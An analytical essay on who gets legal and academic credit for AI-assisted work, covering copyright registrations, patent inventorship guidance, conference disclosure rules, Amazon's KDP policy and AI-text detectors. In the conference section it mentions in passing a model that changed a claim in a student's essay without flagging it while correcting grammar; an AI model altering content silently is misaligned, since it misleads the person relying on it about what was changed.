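An artist can give an AI system their own picture rather than only a description. Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with rosebuds by hand, fed the drawing to a system and asked for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The system added realistic lips, three-dimensional rosebuds, lighting and shadows. The Office registered the work in March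 2023 after Kashtanova disclaimed these additions, and limited the registration to the human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" in the output.

Ankit Sahni also started with a picture of his own, a photograph of a sunset over a building, and had software called RAGHAV render it in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In December 2023, the Office's review board upheld the refusal to register the result, *Suryast*. It found that Sahni had too little creative control over the output, and the Office later added that the output did not clearly show his photograph. Sahni sued in May 2026. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) prints the photograph, the van Gogh and the final image side by side.

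IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, presents Sahni's facts sympathetically, saying that the photograph is his, he chose the style, both are visible in the result, and it is unclear what he could disclaim. The last point seems weaker than the others, since Sahni could presumably disclaim the brushwork, as Kashtanova disclaimed the lips and the lighting.

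The harder problem for the Office is that perceptibility is a matter of degree. The same photograph and instruction could produce a recognisable building at a mild setting and a swirl at a strong one. The artist would have contributed the same thing to both images but would have rights only in the first. This is defensible because copyright protects what is in the work, not what went into making it. But an artist may not know whether an image qualifies for protection until the software has finished.

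### Choosing, arranging and altering

In an earlier case, Kashtanova applied on 15 September 2022 to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The Copyright Office registered it, then discovered how Kashtanova had made the pictures and reopened the case. Kashtanova said that making them had taken hundreds or thousands of prompts.

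In February 2023 the US Copyright Office decided to replace its registration of Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* with a narrower one. The new registration covered the text, which Kashtanova had written, and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures on each page, but not the AI-generated pictures themselves. A rival who reprinted the comic would infringe, but one who used a single picture of Zarya on a poster probably would not. The Office said Kashtanova's own edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship if they were creative enough.

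An artist can also arrange elements within a single image. Midjourney, for example, demonstrates its inpainting tool by replacing a stretch of meadow trail with a stream. The Copyright Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is creative enough for copyright depends on the case. The Office generally will not register a combination of only two or three elements.

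*A Single Piece of American Cheese* passed this test in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, profiled in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026), built up the image by marking one region after another, generating new content for each and choosing what to keep. The Office first refused the application but, after seeing more evidence of how he had worked, registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

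Keirsey would fail a test based on the share of machine-made content, because AI generated the visual material in his picture. He has a copyright because he decided which pieces went where. But the copyright is thin, so somebody who copied one fragment, or made another picture of a woman with cheese on her face, would probably not infringe it.

### The duty to disclaim

The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than de minimis (trivial) and exclude it from their claim. This duty predates AI. In 1909 the Office's forms already required a description of the new matter in a republished book, and a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel still has to disclaim the novel. The disclaimer can be a few words long, and applicants don't have to list the tools they used or say how much of the work each one produced.

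When an applicant excludes AI-generated material, courts and possible copyists can see what the registration covers. An applicant who conceals that material risks losing the registration, as Kashtanova's case shows. In a 2023 dispute over ordinary artwork, a federal court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material.

The system's weakness is that the Office mostly has to take applicants' word for what they did. Even an honest applicant can have difficulty, since a novelist who has run her manuscript through a language model may not know which sentences are still entirely hers. The Office has set no numerical threshold for what counts as "trivial", and it has conceded that closer cases may arise.

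The Office reports that by January 2026 it had registered thousands of works created using AI, compared with hundreds a year earlier. This counts against critics who accuse it of categorically refusing to register works with any AI involvement in their expressive elements. The accusation fits its treatment of prompts better, since the Office has not yet accepted any amount of prompting as enough on its own.

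### What the courts have decided

US courts have settled that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed, relying on the text of the Copyright Act. The Act generally protects a work for the author's life plus 70 years and gives certain rights to the author's widow, widower or children, which makes no sense if the author is a machine.

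Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court did not consider this argument because he had given it up before the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling stands, but it applies to a man who claimed no creative role, unlike almost everyone else who uses an image generator.

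In 2022 Jason Allen won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. That September he applied to register the copyright, listing himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office learned from national news coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked him to explain.

Allen said that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He picked one, asked for variations and eventually accepted a result. He then enlarged the image, repaired flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program. He said his prompts covered the scene, tone, colours, composition and period, but he would not reveal the wording, comparing that to explaining a magic trick.

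The examiner accepted that Allen's edits added new creative authorship and was willing to consider registering them if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. Allen declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued the head of the Copyright Office in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*).

### Allen's case and the government's answer

Allen relies mainly on a comparison with photographers, who own their pictures even when chance supplied the best part and who need not place every visual detail by hand. He accuses the Copyright Office of a double standard for demanding precise control from AI users but never from photographers. He also cites a 1951 case about engravings, in which a court said that an artist who makes an accidental variation, perhaps because a clap of thunder startled her, may adopt it as her own.

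Allen adds that the standard for creativity is low and that a picture that won a competition must meet it. He argues that his prompts, which he refined over 600 times, expressed his conception of the scene. He also objects that the Office has turned the 1965 question about human authorship into a legal requirement. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that Edward Lee, a law professor who writes for the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, filed a brief supporting him.

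The government replies that Allen supplied ideas and approved the result, like a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It treats the 624 attempts as evidence against him, because a person who controlled the image would not have needed so many. Midjourney warns users in its instructions, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, that "anything you leave out will be randomized". A request for a party with no cake will probably produce an image with a cake. A request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour.

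The prize does not help Allen much, because the Copyright Office objected that most of the picture's creativity was not his, not that the picture lacked creativity. The engraving case does not fit well either, since an artist startled by thunder still makes the mark with her own hand. Allen also deprived himself of his best evidence by keeping his prompts secret, because without them nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got.

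But the secrecy also left a gap in the government's case, which relies on Midjourney's general advice and on other people's prompts for rabbits and pitchers. Those prompts were much simpler than one revised hundreds of times. The government also argues that Allen could only accept or reject an entire image at each stage. This is slightly unfair to him, because by its own account the variations he requested kept the chosen image's overall style and composition. He therefore had a little control over the result, although he could not decide what changed.

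A ruling may settle less than either side hopes, because a court reviewing an agency's decision mainly considers whether it was arbitrary or contrary to law. The government argues that the most Allen could win is a new review of his application. The judge will still find it hard to avoid deciding whether Allen was the author of the Midjourney image, since he had to disclaim it only if he was not. As of May 2026, both sides had finished their written arguments and the Colorado court had not ruled, according to IP & Media Law Updates.

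### How much control a photographer has

The U.S. Copyright Office considers how much control the person had, not whether anyone could have predicted the result. This standard weakens some of the Office's own evidence. When the same prompt produced a second, different cat, the Office took it as a further sign that the prompter lacked control. Yet some systems let a user fix the random starting point with a number called a seed, so that the same prompt returns nearly the same picture. The user could then predict the second cat but would still not have chosen its breed.

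Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop would land in his drip paintings, but he chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. Random variation is therefore weak evidence about authorship. The Copyright Office's list of what the prompt left open is better evidence.

Photographers don't control everything in their pictures either. A wildlife photographer whose camera is triggered by an animal does not choose the animal's pose. Someone taking a snapshot on a phone points it and presses a button, and software adjusts the focus and colours. These people make fewer decisions than Allen did, and he is right that the Copyright Office would readily register their pictures.

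The government answers that a photographer's copyright covers only what the photographer contributed. In a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter past a church, an appeals court denied protection to the piggyback pose, the clothes, the items they carried and the church under a blue sky. So Allen and the photographer would each own only what they added.

The photographer and the Midjourney user are still in different positions, because the photographer does not have to disclaim the church. A fair reason for this is that anyone looking at the photograph knows the photographer did not build the church, and the Copyright Office does not require disclaimers for obvious material. Nobody can tell from a Midjourney picture which parts its user asked for, so the disclaimer gives the public information they could not get from the picture.

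Photographers and prompters also differ in how far their choices narrow the result. A photographer who points a camera from one spot has fixed a single angle. A user who types "medium shot" has chosen a category that thousands of different pictures would fit, and the system produces one of them. The details a photographer leaves open, such as the weather or a passing fox, are facts about the world. A prompter leaves composition, light and faces to the system, although copyright protects these when a person chooses them.

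This seems to me the best defence of the Office's position, but it does not justify an absolute rule about prompts. It implies that the user's copyright claim should grow with the number of choices the user has fixed, and a long enough description could fix many.

### Models that follow instructions

The Office wrote that if users gain more control over the expressive elements, "a different conclusion may be called for". The *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* from the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners, describes this as leaving the door open. The Office also noted that users may have less control as systems get better at rewriting their prompts.

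A better model would fix only one of the two defects in the cat picture. Gemini left out the wood specified in the prompt, and a model that follows prompts more closely would include it. Gemini also chose the cat's breed, because the prompt did not mention one. Even a model that followed prompts perfectly would have to give the cat some sort of fur, so only a more specific prompt can remove that kind of choice.

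The Office said that, in theory, a user might someday control so much that the system's contribution became mechanical, like that of the man who printed the maps. It added in a footnote that this would raise questions about the usefulness of AI in creative work. People use image generators largely because they fill in what the user cannot draw or has not thought about, and a prompt that left nothing open would be about as much trouble to write as the picture would be to paint. Better models are therefore unlikely to make ordinary prompters authors.

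Editing images by conversation is more likely to blur the line. Models that began to appear in early 2025 let a user change part of an image with a request in plain English and keep much of the rest. A user might ask for a grey cat, then ask the model to turn its head, then to move the pipe to the other side, each time building on the last version. This is much closer to the Christian publishers' work with their painter than to spinning a roulette wheel.

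The government specified that Allen's case does not concern these models. If the Office follows its own reasoning about Midjourney's inpainting tool and *American Cheese*, a person who makes enough such changes should at least be able to claim copyright in the arrangement. The Office would then have to decide whether typing "move the pipe" differs from dragging it with a mouse. The instruction and the result could be the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why a user who types should lose her copyright.

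### Chinese courts and the record of the process

Other countries that have considered the question also require a human author, but they differ on what that person must do. South Korea's guidance is close to the American position. It protects human changes to AI output and creative selections of it, but not the output alone. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of Japan's guidelines, the relevant factors include the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts and the user's choice among the results. The Office itself gives no weight to the number of attempts.

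In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court went further than any American decision. A man had generated an image with Stable Diffusion and sued somebody who used it without permission. The court held that he was its author because his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning, those prompts would be ideas, which copyright does not protect.

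A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, later refused copyright protection for Midjourney pictures of a children's chair shaped like a butterfly. The designer could not reproduce the pictures or supply original records of how they were made, and so could not prove making enough creative choices. Neither ruling binds other Chinese courts.

The two outcomes conflict less than they appear to. Both courts accepted that prompting can be creative work and asked for proof that the person had done it. That approach lets courts avoid the question of what a prompt controls, but it rewards people who keep their drafts, so someone with a good archive may win despite having little influence over the picture. Allen, who kept his prompts secret, might well have lost under the Chinese approach too.

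## Credit for inventions and research papers

Copyright does not protect ideas, so an artist who supplies only the idea for a picture gets no rights in it. A patent does protect one kind of idea, a new solution to a practical problem, and American law treats the person who thought of the solution as its inventor. People who prompt AI systems might therefore do better under patent law, but only if the idea they contribute is complete. If an engineer asks a model for a better battery, the model may supply the part that completes the idea.

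### What an inventor must have in mind

In US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", a definition judges took from an 1890 treatise. The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive research or experimentation. Because conception is mental, courts ask whether the inventor could describe the invention in detail.

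Building an invention, which patent lawyers call reducing it to practice, does not normally make someone an inventor. If an engineer designs a gearbox and a workshop makes it, the machinists have no claim to be inventors. The rule is less strict in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where a researcher may not know which compound she has until an experiment succeeds. Courts can then treat the successful experiment as the moment of conception, but an accidental result that nobody recognises does not count.

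Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his Creativity Machine, also tested whether an AI system could be credited with conceiving an invention. He filed patent applications for a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention and for a drinks container based on fractal geometry. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor and maintained that neither he nor any other person met the criteria for inventorship.

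The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications in 2020. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and the court found "no ambiguity" in the text, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

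The Federal Circuit noted that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI, which is the question nearly every real applicant has. The ruling also rests on the meaning of one word in a statute, so it has no bearing on what machines can do. The USPTO later accepted that an AI system may perform acts that would make a human being an inventor. If that happens and no person has contributed enough to count as an inventor, nobody can patent the invention.

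### From significant contribution to mere tool

In February 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, the USPTO issued *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which adapted the Pannu factors. These factors, named after a 1998 case, determine whether someone who worked with others is a joint inventor. The person must contribute significantly to the invention, and the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole or merely explain what the field already knows. The USPTO applied these factors to a person working alone with an AI system, in effect treating the system as a collaborator that could not be named as an inventor.

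Someone working alone with an AI system therefore had to contribute a significant part of the idea, but not all of it. This applied to every claim, meaning each numbered statement of what the patent covers, so an examiner could reject the claims in which the AI system had done everything and leave the others. A person who only gave the system a problem might not qualify as an inventor, but someone who designed a prompt to get a particular solution could. Somebody who trained a system for a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produced. Owning or overseeing the system was not enough by itself.

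The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) objected that the USPTO had never applied the Pannu factors to inventions made with other tools and did not explain why it should apply them to inventions made with AI. The obvious reason is that, unlike a microscope, AI can propose solutions. Still, the factors are a test for sharing credit between people, so they fit badly when only one person is involved.

Under a new director, John Squires, the USPTO accepted the substance of this objection. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of the earlier text and confined the Pannu factors to inventions with more than one human contributor. The standard is now the same whether or not anyone used AI, and a person working alone with AI must have conceived the invention in the traditional sense. The USPTO wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas" but remain tools, like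 laboratory equipment or research databases. It cited an 1853 Supreme Court decision, which held that Samuel Morse was no less an inventor for having taken information and advice from the best sources.

IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) reports that the revision carries out a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, attribute the change to politics, since both versions rely on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to read those decisions more flexibly and lean towards granting patents.

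Taken literally, though, the new standard is harder on a lone user, who must now conceive the whole idea, whereas in 2024 she needed to contribute only a significant share of it. A chemist who sets the target, rules out whole families of compounds and picks the best of the model's suggestions has arguably made a significant contribution without ever forming the complete idea herself. The new guidance is more generous only if she can conceive an invention by reading the model's description of it.

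### When the person only recognises the answer

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a beacon that attracts more attention. The model returns a complete design, she sees that it would work, and she applies for a patent. Under the 2024 guidance, a person who merely recognised the output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, particularly if anyone with ordinary skill could see its value. She could qualify by adding something significant to the design or, in some fields, by running a successful experiment with it. The 2025 guidance does not address her case.

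Some of its wording favours her. The USPTO now asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature the claims require, and she has that knowledge once she has read the design carefully. She can also point out that inventors may use other people's ideas, and that she has no rival inventor, because the law does not recognise the machine as one.

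The case against her seems stronger. Conception is the formation of the idea in the inventor's mind, and this idea was complete before it reached hers. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that deriving and appreciating someone else's invention is not conception. That decision stands, although she could argue that it concerns inventions taken from other people. The comparison with Morse does not help her much either, since he gathered information and advice for a telegraph that he conceived. The USPTO describes AI as a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes what she would have to prove.

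The USPTO did settle the equivalent question for plants. The inventor of a new variety must have contributed to creating it, recognised that it was unique and reproduced it asexually, even if the variety was developed with AI. The rule comes from a court's reading of the separate statute on plant patents, so it does not automatically extend to beacons, though it is hard to see why inventing a beacon should require less.

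The engineer would probably get her patent. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Copyright applicants must disclaim what an AI system supplied, but the 2025 guidance creates no such duty for patent applicants. She would have to declare that she believed she was the original inventor, and she might sincerely believe it. Any serious challenge would probably come years later, from a competitor using her chat logs as evidence. Thaler, who openly denied that any person had invented his beacon, was refused a patent.

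### An algorithm with three human authors

Scientists also give credit for ideas, mostly by naming people as authors, though they have no patent examiner to satisfy. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables that joins a group of towns along the available routes. An algorithm runs in linear time if the number of steps it takes grows in proportion to the size of the network.

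Computer scientists had a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices. The best one without randomness was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays in single digits for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor was a famous problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife Dana, also a theorist, had spent about two years on it.

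Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers on how they solved it. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Their position would be weak by the standard of conception. Choosing a well-known problem only sets a goal, and checking a solution comes after somebody or something has found it. The simplification might have counted as a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance, depending on how much it changed. Before writing that guidance, the USPTO received conflicting opinions on whether AI could make patentable contributions when a person had only given it a problem. The American Intellectual Property Law Association believed that the core inventive concepts remained with people.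 An international federation of patent attorneys answered that AI was becoming able to make such contributions. The spanning-tree paper is evidence for the federation's view, at least in mathematics.

AI's contributions to other papers from the same month were smaller and less clearly defined. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) began with the researchers' proof that a network contains nearly a certain number of spanning trees with the properties they wanted. GPT-6 Astra conjectured that they could get the full number and suggested an approach. The researchers examined it, then built a proof with a substantially different structure, so the published proof was largely their own work.

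*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges AI in a single sentence, which credits two OpenAI models with having "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with drafting. "Assisted" could mean that the models filled in routine steps or that they found the step on which the result depends.

### STOC asks for an explanation

In computer science, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields, so their rules matter a great deal for careers. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is among the leading conferences for work like the spanning-tree algorithm. Its programme committee of 99 researchers voted for a set of rules for the 2027 meeting, which it calls experiments. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives as the reason that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem,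 the area or why anyone cares.

The committee feared a flood of papers, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions to SODA, another theory conference, had just risen by 50%, and those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

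STOC responded by allowing AI and making people answer for what they submit. Nobody may be an author on more than five papers. All authors must be human, their names appear on the submission, and the paper is public from the start. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and the editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

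The cap of five submissions per author does not seem to have limited the volume much. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The cap restrains only the most prolific authors, and a newcomer with a subscription to a good model is unlikely to reach it.

The video is a better idea, but it does not test whether speakers can answer questions, which was the committee's worry. An author could have a model write the script and rehearse it until it sounded natural, and co-authors who do not appear need not understand the paper. If every submission came with a video, the committee and its outside reviewers would also have at least 555 hours to watch, so most videos will probably serve as a deterrent and as something to consult when a paper looks suspicious. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal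 more, but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

### The exemption for copy-editing

STOC still distinguishes assistive from generative use in deciding what authors must disclose. Its call for papers requires them to disclose substantive use of AI but exempts "minor copy-editing and grammar or clarity improvements" to their own text. The committee takes a stricter tone in its explanation of the rules, where it expects everyone to disclose fully how they used AI and suggests a paragraph on "AI methodology" in every paper, even those written without AI.

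FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, applied the same line more strictly until this year. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the 2026 rules prohibited authors from generating text with language models but let them use the models for formatting, grammar or fluency if they disclosed it. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they take full responsibility for the work and disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. AI systems still cannot be authors. The change brings FAccT closer to the general authorship policy of ACM, the computing society that sponsors both conferences.

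| Conference | AI-generated content | Help with grammar |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2026 | Prohibited | Allowed with disclosure |
| FAccT 2027 | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed |
| STOC 2027 | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed without disclosure if minor |

FAccT had asked its reviewers to enforce a ban they could rarely check, since finished text seldom shows whether a model corrected a paragraph or wrote it. That uncertainty matters less under the new rules, because an author who misclassifies a rewrite as copy-editing has left out a disclosure, whereas a year earlier she would have broken the ban. If the model changes a claim without flagging it while correcting the grammar, as Claude Haiku did with the student's essay, she is responsible for the claim either way.

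### Having the idea or answering for it

Both conferences now decide who may be an author mainly by who takes responsibility for the work, rather than by who had the idea. STOC also asks for evidence that somebody understands the work. Understanding can be tested by talking to the person, whereas the evidence of where an idea came from is in a chat log that the author controls. Responsibility is also a useful criterion because a model cannot correct the paper a year later or suffer any damage to its reputation if the paper is wrong.

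Understanding has also become scarcer relative to results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, and she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, shows that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why and where else the method could be useful. Khanna, Putterman and Song deserve credit for doing that kind of work for their algorithm.

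A person who understands a result that a model produced may not deserve the same credit as someone who found it themselves. Universities read a list of publications partly as evidence that a person can have good ideas, and a result that a model produced is poor evidence of that. A rule that gives credit for understanding a result lets somebody with access to the strongest model, and the skill to follow its answer, take the place of a person who spent two years on the problem and nearly solved it. Such a rule may also push students towards problems that models can currently solve.

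Disclosure partly meets this objection because it separates the two kinds of credit. The byline shows who is responsible for the paper, and the paragraph on AI shows where the ideas came from, so a hiring committee can give less credit for ideas that came from AI. But this works only if researchers are candid, and being candid loses them credit. The spanning-tree researchers gave up most of theirs in one sentence, while a vaguer team could have written "assisted" and kept it. The computer scientist Uriel Feige went further than disclosure in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), which proposed separate tracks for submissions because work done almost entirely by AI was becoming more frequent.

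How much the objection matters also depends on what research is for. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (2026), Clément Canonne, another theorist, asks senior colleagues that question and suggests creating knowledge, spreading it through society and training students as possible answers. A person who can explain a machine's proof has done the job if the purpose is to spread knowledge or train people, but not if authorship is a prize for originality.

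The argument from understanding is much weaker for patents. The researchers who published the spanning-tree algorithm gave it to everybody, and having their names on the paper doesn't restrict anyone else. A patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention. In 2024 the USPTO warned against "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity", and the engineer with the beacon is a good example. She understands the design and can answer for it, but so could any competitor who typed the same request a day later, and the patent would let her stop that competitor from using the design.

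## Amazon's disclosure rule for books, and whether such rules can be checked

People who publish their own books face a disclosure rule much like STOC's rule for computer scientists. Most of them sell through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), an Amazon service that lets anyone sell an e-book or paperback without a publisher. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), self-publishers registered more than 3.5 million titles in the United States in 2025. That is about seven times the number of applications the US Copyright Office handles in a year.

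Amazon introduced the rule in September 2023, as Cader reported in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (2023). Amazon still uses, word for word, the definition of AI-generated content that The Bookseller quoted in *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*.

Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* class text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool made them, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if the writer created it herself and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it. A writer has to declare AI-generated content, including cover art, whenever she publishes a new book or republishes an edited one. She doesn't have to declare AI-assisted content, or that she got ideas from a chatbot if she then wrote the text herself.

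Amazon classifies AI translations as AI-generated. A Portuguese novelist who uses a model to translate her own book into English has to declare the English edition, although the European Commission exempts such translation from marking.

The guidelines tell writers to "inform us", meaning Amazon. They do not require anyone to inform readers, and they do not explain what Amazon does with the information.

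### Two routes to the same page

Suppose two novelists, Ruth and Tom, are each writing a scene. Ruth drafts hers and has a model rework it sentence by sentence. Tom has a model draft his and then reworks it sentence by sentence himself. By chance, they end up with identical pages. Amazon requires Tom, but not Ruth, to declare the page, even though he may have typed every word of his final version and the model may have supplied every word of hers.

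| First draft | What happens next | Amazon's category | Declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | AI corrects the commas | AI-assisted | No |
| Writer | AI reworks every sentence | Apparently AI-assisted | Apparently not |
| Writer | AI translates the text | AI-generated | Yes |
| AI | Writer corrects the commas | AI-generated | Yes |
| AI | Writer reworks every sentence | AI-generated | Yes |

Ruth's case is unclear because Amazon sets no limit on how far a tool may "improve" a text before it has created a new one. One could argue that a model that has replaced all of Ruth's sentences has made "the actual content". But the guidelines have no test like the Commission's for whether an edit changes the meaning, style or intent, so Ruth could honestly read them in her favour.

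There are decent reasons to base the rule on whether the writer or the AI produced the first draft. A writer usually knows whether she wrote the first draft, but is less likely to know which sentences are still hers. If heavy editing could turn generated text into assisted text, anyone who generated a novel in an afternoon could claim to have edited it heavily. The first draft also determines much of what later drafts contain.

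There is some evidence for the last of these. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) counted the rhetorical links between clauses, such as contrast, cause and elaboration, in several kinds of text. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of links, human texts and their AI-polished versions scored 0.92 on average, and AI texts and their later edited versions scored 0.95. Human and AI-generated texts scored 0.84 against each other. So the drafter does seem to leave a trace in the text's structure, and Ruth and Tom would rarely end up with the same page in practice. But the trace is not strong, since the polished texts also scored 0.89 against the AI-generated ones.

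The rule also fits badly with the way many people now write. A writer may dictate a paragraph, have a model extend it, cut half of the extension, ask for a new ending and then rewrite that ending. Whether AI "created" or "improved" the text depends on whether one looks at the ending alone or at the whole paragraph.

### Detectors and lightly polished writing

If disclosure depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft, anyone checking would need to find evidence of that in the finished book. The usual tools are AI-text detectors. Some measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and others learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Most return a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text by mistake.

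Detectors can be very good at recognising text that a model wrote from scratch. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) notes that Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, catches over 99% of AI text in its makers' own evaluation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.004%. It did much worse on mathematics, catching only about a third of the proofs that leading models wrote. The paper's own detector, which works from a picture of the page, caught 92% of those proofs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A writer who publishes a book written entirely by a model, with no changes, therefore runs a real risk of being caught.

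AI-polished writing is harder to check. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 texts that people had written before language models were in wide use and had five models polish each one at eleven levels, from "extremely minor" changes to altering 75% of the words. They discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much and ran the remaining 14,700 or so through 12 detectors.

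One detector, GLTR, flagged about 7% of the untouched human texts, but 41% after OpenAI's GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes to them. When a small, old model (Llama 2) did the light polishing, among commercial detectors ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

More polishing did not reliably produce more flags. Another detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. A third flagged 10.1% of texts when AI had been told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it had been told to change 75%. Flag rates also varied with the model used. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts that Llama 2 had barely polished, against 25% to 32% for newer models, so a writer using an older model would be more likely to be flagged for the same request.

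Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule being enforced. AI edited all of the polished texts, so flagging every one would be correct under a rule that required disclosure of any AI use. Under Amazon's rule they all count as AI-assisted, so flagging them would wrongly accuse their writers. The products have also changed since early 2025, and Llama 2 was already old then. The most important finding here is that a flag is a poor measure of how much editing was done, and newer work has studied this directly.

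### Measuring how much AI changed

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores how much AI has edited a text. Several of them work for Pangram Labs, which sells detectors, so they have an interest in the result. They had three commercial models edit human texts written before 2022, using 303 instructions, and measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. They then trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its scores followed the amount of change better than those of Pangram's ordinary detector, which were mostly close to 0 or 1.

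This is progress, and it would suit a teacher who allows proofreading but forbids ghostwriting. It does not help Amazon, because Thai and colleagues say they are not trying to attribute authorship, which they think is often hopeless. If a person writes a paragraph and a model replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas are the person's and the words are the model's, so it would be wrong to label any single word as written by either one.

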